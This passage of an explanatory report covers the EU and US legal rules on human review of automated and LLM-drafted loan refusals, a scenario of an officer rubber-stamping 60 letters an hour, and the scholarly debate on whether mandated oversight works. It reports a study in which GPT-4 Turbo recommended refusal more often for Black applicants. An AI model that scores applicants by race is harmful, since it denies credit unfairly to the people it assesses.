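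Despite the prohibition, a lender may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention, present their case and contest the result.

Lenders could once argue that a score was only information and that their staff made the decision. The CJEU largely ruled out this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then refused. It told the applicant the score and how scoring worked in general, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

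The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the Court relied on the fact that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If the Court had ruled otherwise, applicants would have been stuck, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that knew how the score arose would not have counted as making a decision.

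The ruling concerned a probability, not a written recommendation, so it doesn't settle whether the same reasoning applies to an LLM's draft refusal, although it could well apply. How often officers follow the system would be important evidence but not conclusive, since an officer who carefully checks an accurate system will also usually agree with it. The officers in Zhejiang clearly didn't just follow the AI, because they often approved loans against its advice.

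The 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from European data protection authorities require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Applicants can also ask how an automated decision came about. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that sending someone a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data. A bank can produce such an explanation by changing the data in a copy of the applicant's file and recalculating the score.

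The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further because it isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If automated processing of personal data is involved in assessing a consumer, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their view and have the lender review the decision. The pallet maker couldn't use these rights when borrowing for her production line, because the directive doesn't cover business loans.

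### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American federal lending law gives applicants no general right to a human decision, but it does require lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

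The regulation does not let lenders give vague reasons, such as that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or to reach a qualifying score. Its official commentary also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender therefore breaks the rule if its letter cites late customer payments when an old loan lowered the score, even if the customers did pay late.

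Regulation B covers business loans, unlike the EU's consumer rules. Firms with revenue of up to $1 million get much the same protection as consumers, while larger firms generally have to ask in writing for the lender's reasons.

### The 2026 change to fair-lending rules

American lenders must not treat an applicant worse because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. Until July 2026, Regulation B also allowed claims of disparate impact, where a rule applied equally to everyone harms one group more without sufficient justification. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this form of liability from 21 July. For the first time in nearly 50 years, the Bureau took the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorize such claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed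 the change.

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* criticizes the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the Bureau's interpretation. Mortgage lenders must also consider the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. The rule's other main changes concern special credit programs for particular groups and statements that discourage people from applying, but it leaves the duty to give reasons in place.

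For a bank that uses an LLM, the change matters most when nobody intended harm. The bank still has a legal problem if the model recommends refusal more often when an application states that the applicant is Black, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Bowen and colleagues' test. But if the model marks down short, plainly written letters, and one ethnic group writes more of them, the bank now faces less risk under Regulation B and has less legal reason to look for the pattern.

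### American supervisors and generative AI

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit-scoring model. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI because it is too new and fast-changing, but they still expect a bank's ordinary risk management to guide its controls on such tools. The guidance should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it.

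When a bank uses both models on one loan file, the guidance therefore covers the credit-scoring model but not the LLM that reads the officer's notes. But if the LLM's label "family support: yes" becomes an input to the score, the bank should examine that label when it tests the credit-scoring model, because the guidance treats input quality as part of a model's risk.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. These experts examine the model as a whole, so their work doesn't replace checking individual memos. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

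In November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The name means AI and follows a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right level of control may depend on the consequences of a mistake, whether the bank can reverse it, and how many cases the system handles.

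The framework ranks risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC (2026) suggests that a simple program allowed to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model limited to internal drafting. This ranking is reasonable if someone checks the draft, but a drafted credit memo can have large consequences if the committee reads nothing else.

None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that the agencies' umbrella group published for examiners in September.

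Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's framework doesn't deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group also criticizes the framework for leaving out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. The first objection is partly right, because the framework leaves it largely to each bank to decide how to meet its existing legal duties, including the duty to give reasons. But those duties still apply, and Morrison Foerster's summary mentions that AI can make an outcome harder to explain.

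The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has been more direct. In an August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumer protection, it told banks to keep a human in the loop while they are at an early stage of using the technology with customers. A person should retain control of decisions and make sure the output is accurate and not misleading. Where possible, customers should also be able to opt out and ask for a person, or at least request a review. Because the circular is about customers, it applies more clearly to a refusal letter than to an internal memo.

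### Sixty refusals an hour

Suppose a bank's LLM reads personal loan applications, recommends which to refuse and drafts the refusal letters. An officer signs 60 letters an hour and almost never changes one. She has one minute for each, enough time to read about 240 words, which covers the letter but not the applicant's file.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does her signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
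| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Probably not. The bank needs an exception and, usually, real review on request. |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Doubtful. She may have the authority to override, but not the time. |
| Regulation B, reasons for refusal | In force | The signature is irrelevant. The reasons must be true and specific. |
| Regulation B, equal treatment | In force, narrower since July | No. She can't see a pattern across applicants from one file. |
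| OCC framework | Not binding | She fits the definition of a human in the loop, but an examiner could question the volume. |

Her signature on the 60 letters adds little legal protection in either the United States or Europe. An American bank could lawfully send them all without her, as long as the reasons given were correct and the decisions didn't discriminate. A European bank might do the same if an exception applied and it properly reviewed the cases of applicants who objected.

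The bank could instead have her review only the applicants who ask. If 3 of the 60 did, she could spend 20 minutes of her hour on each, long enough to open the file and phone the applicant. The other 57 would get no human check, and some of them might not know that their file contained a mistake. To find wrong rejections among them, the bank would also have to review a random sample.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

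Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. He argued that a requirement that doesn't work may still reassure the public, so an agency can adopt a system that nobody would accept if it ran alone. When the system fails, the employee who signed off tends to get more of the blame than the managers who bought it or the company that built it.

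Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get a say on whether they may go ahead.

His argument fits the officer with 60 letters well, but banks differ from government agencies. A bank loses money on bad approvals, so it has its own reason to want reviewers who catch them. It has much less reason to worry about wrong rejections, which rarely show up in its accounts.

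Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of this criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) but object to judging human involvement only by the errors people correct. A person can also give reasons, take responsibility, slow down a hasty process or treat an applicant with respect. For example, an officer who listens to a refused applicant for 20 minutes may be worth having even if she seldom changes the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide which of these jobs the person has and then provide the conditions for doing it.

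Others defend oversight as a way to correct errors under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. This defense doesn't support the bank whose officer signs 60 letters, because she lacks access to the facts. It does support the Zhejiang lender's half-hour interviews, in which officers learned information the AI didn't have, although approval targets and hometown ties sometimes undermined their self-control and intentions.

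The two sides therefore agree about the worst cases but disagree about whether weak oversight is better than none. Green argues that it gives false reassurance. Defenders can answer that even a vague legal requirement gives courts and regulators something to enforce, as when European authorities refused to count token gestures as oversight. Who is right depends partly on whether banks adopt worse systems when they can promise that a person will sign off, which is hard to observe from outside.

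A bank could apply part of Green's test without a new law. None of the binding rules described here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, but a bank can plant errors and measure what share its officers catch. A supervisor could ask for that figure before accepting a signature as a safeguard.
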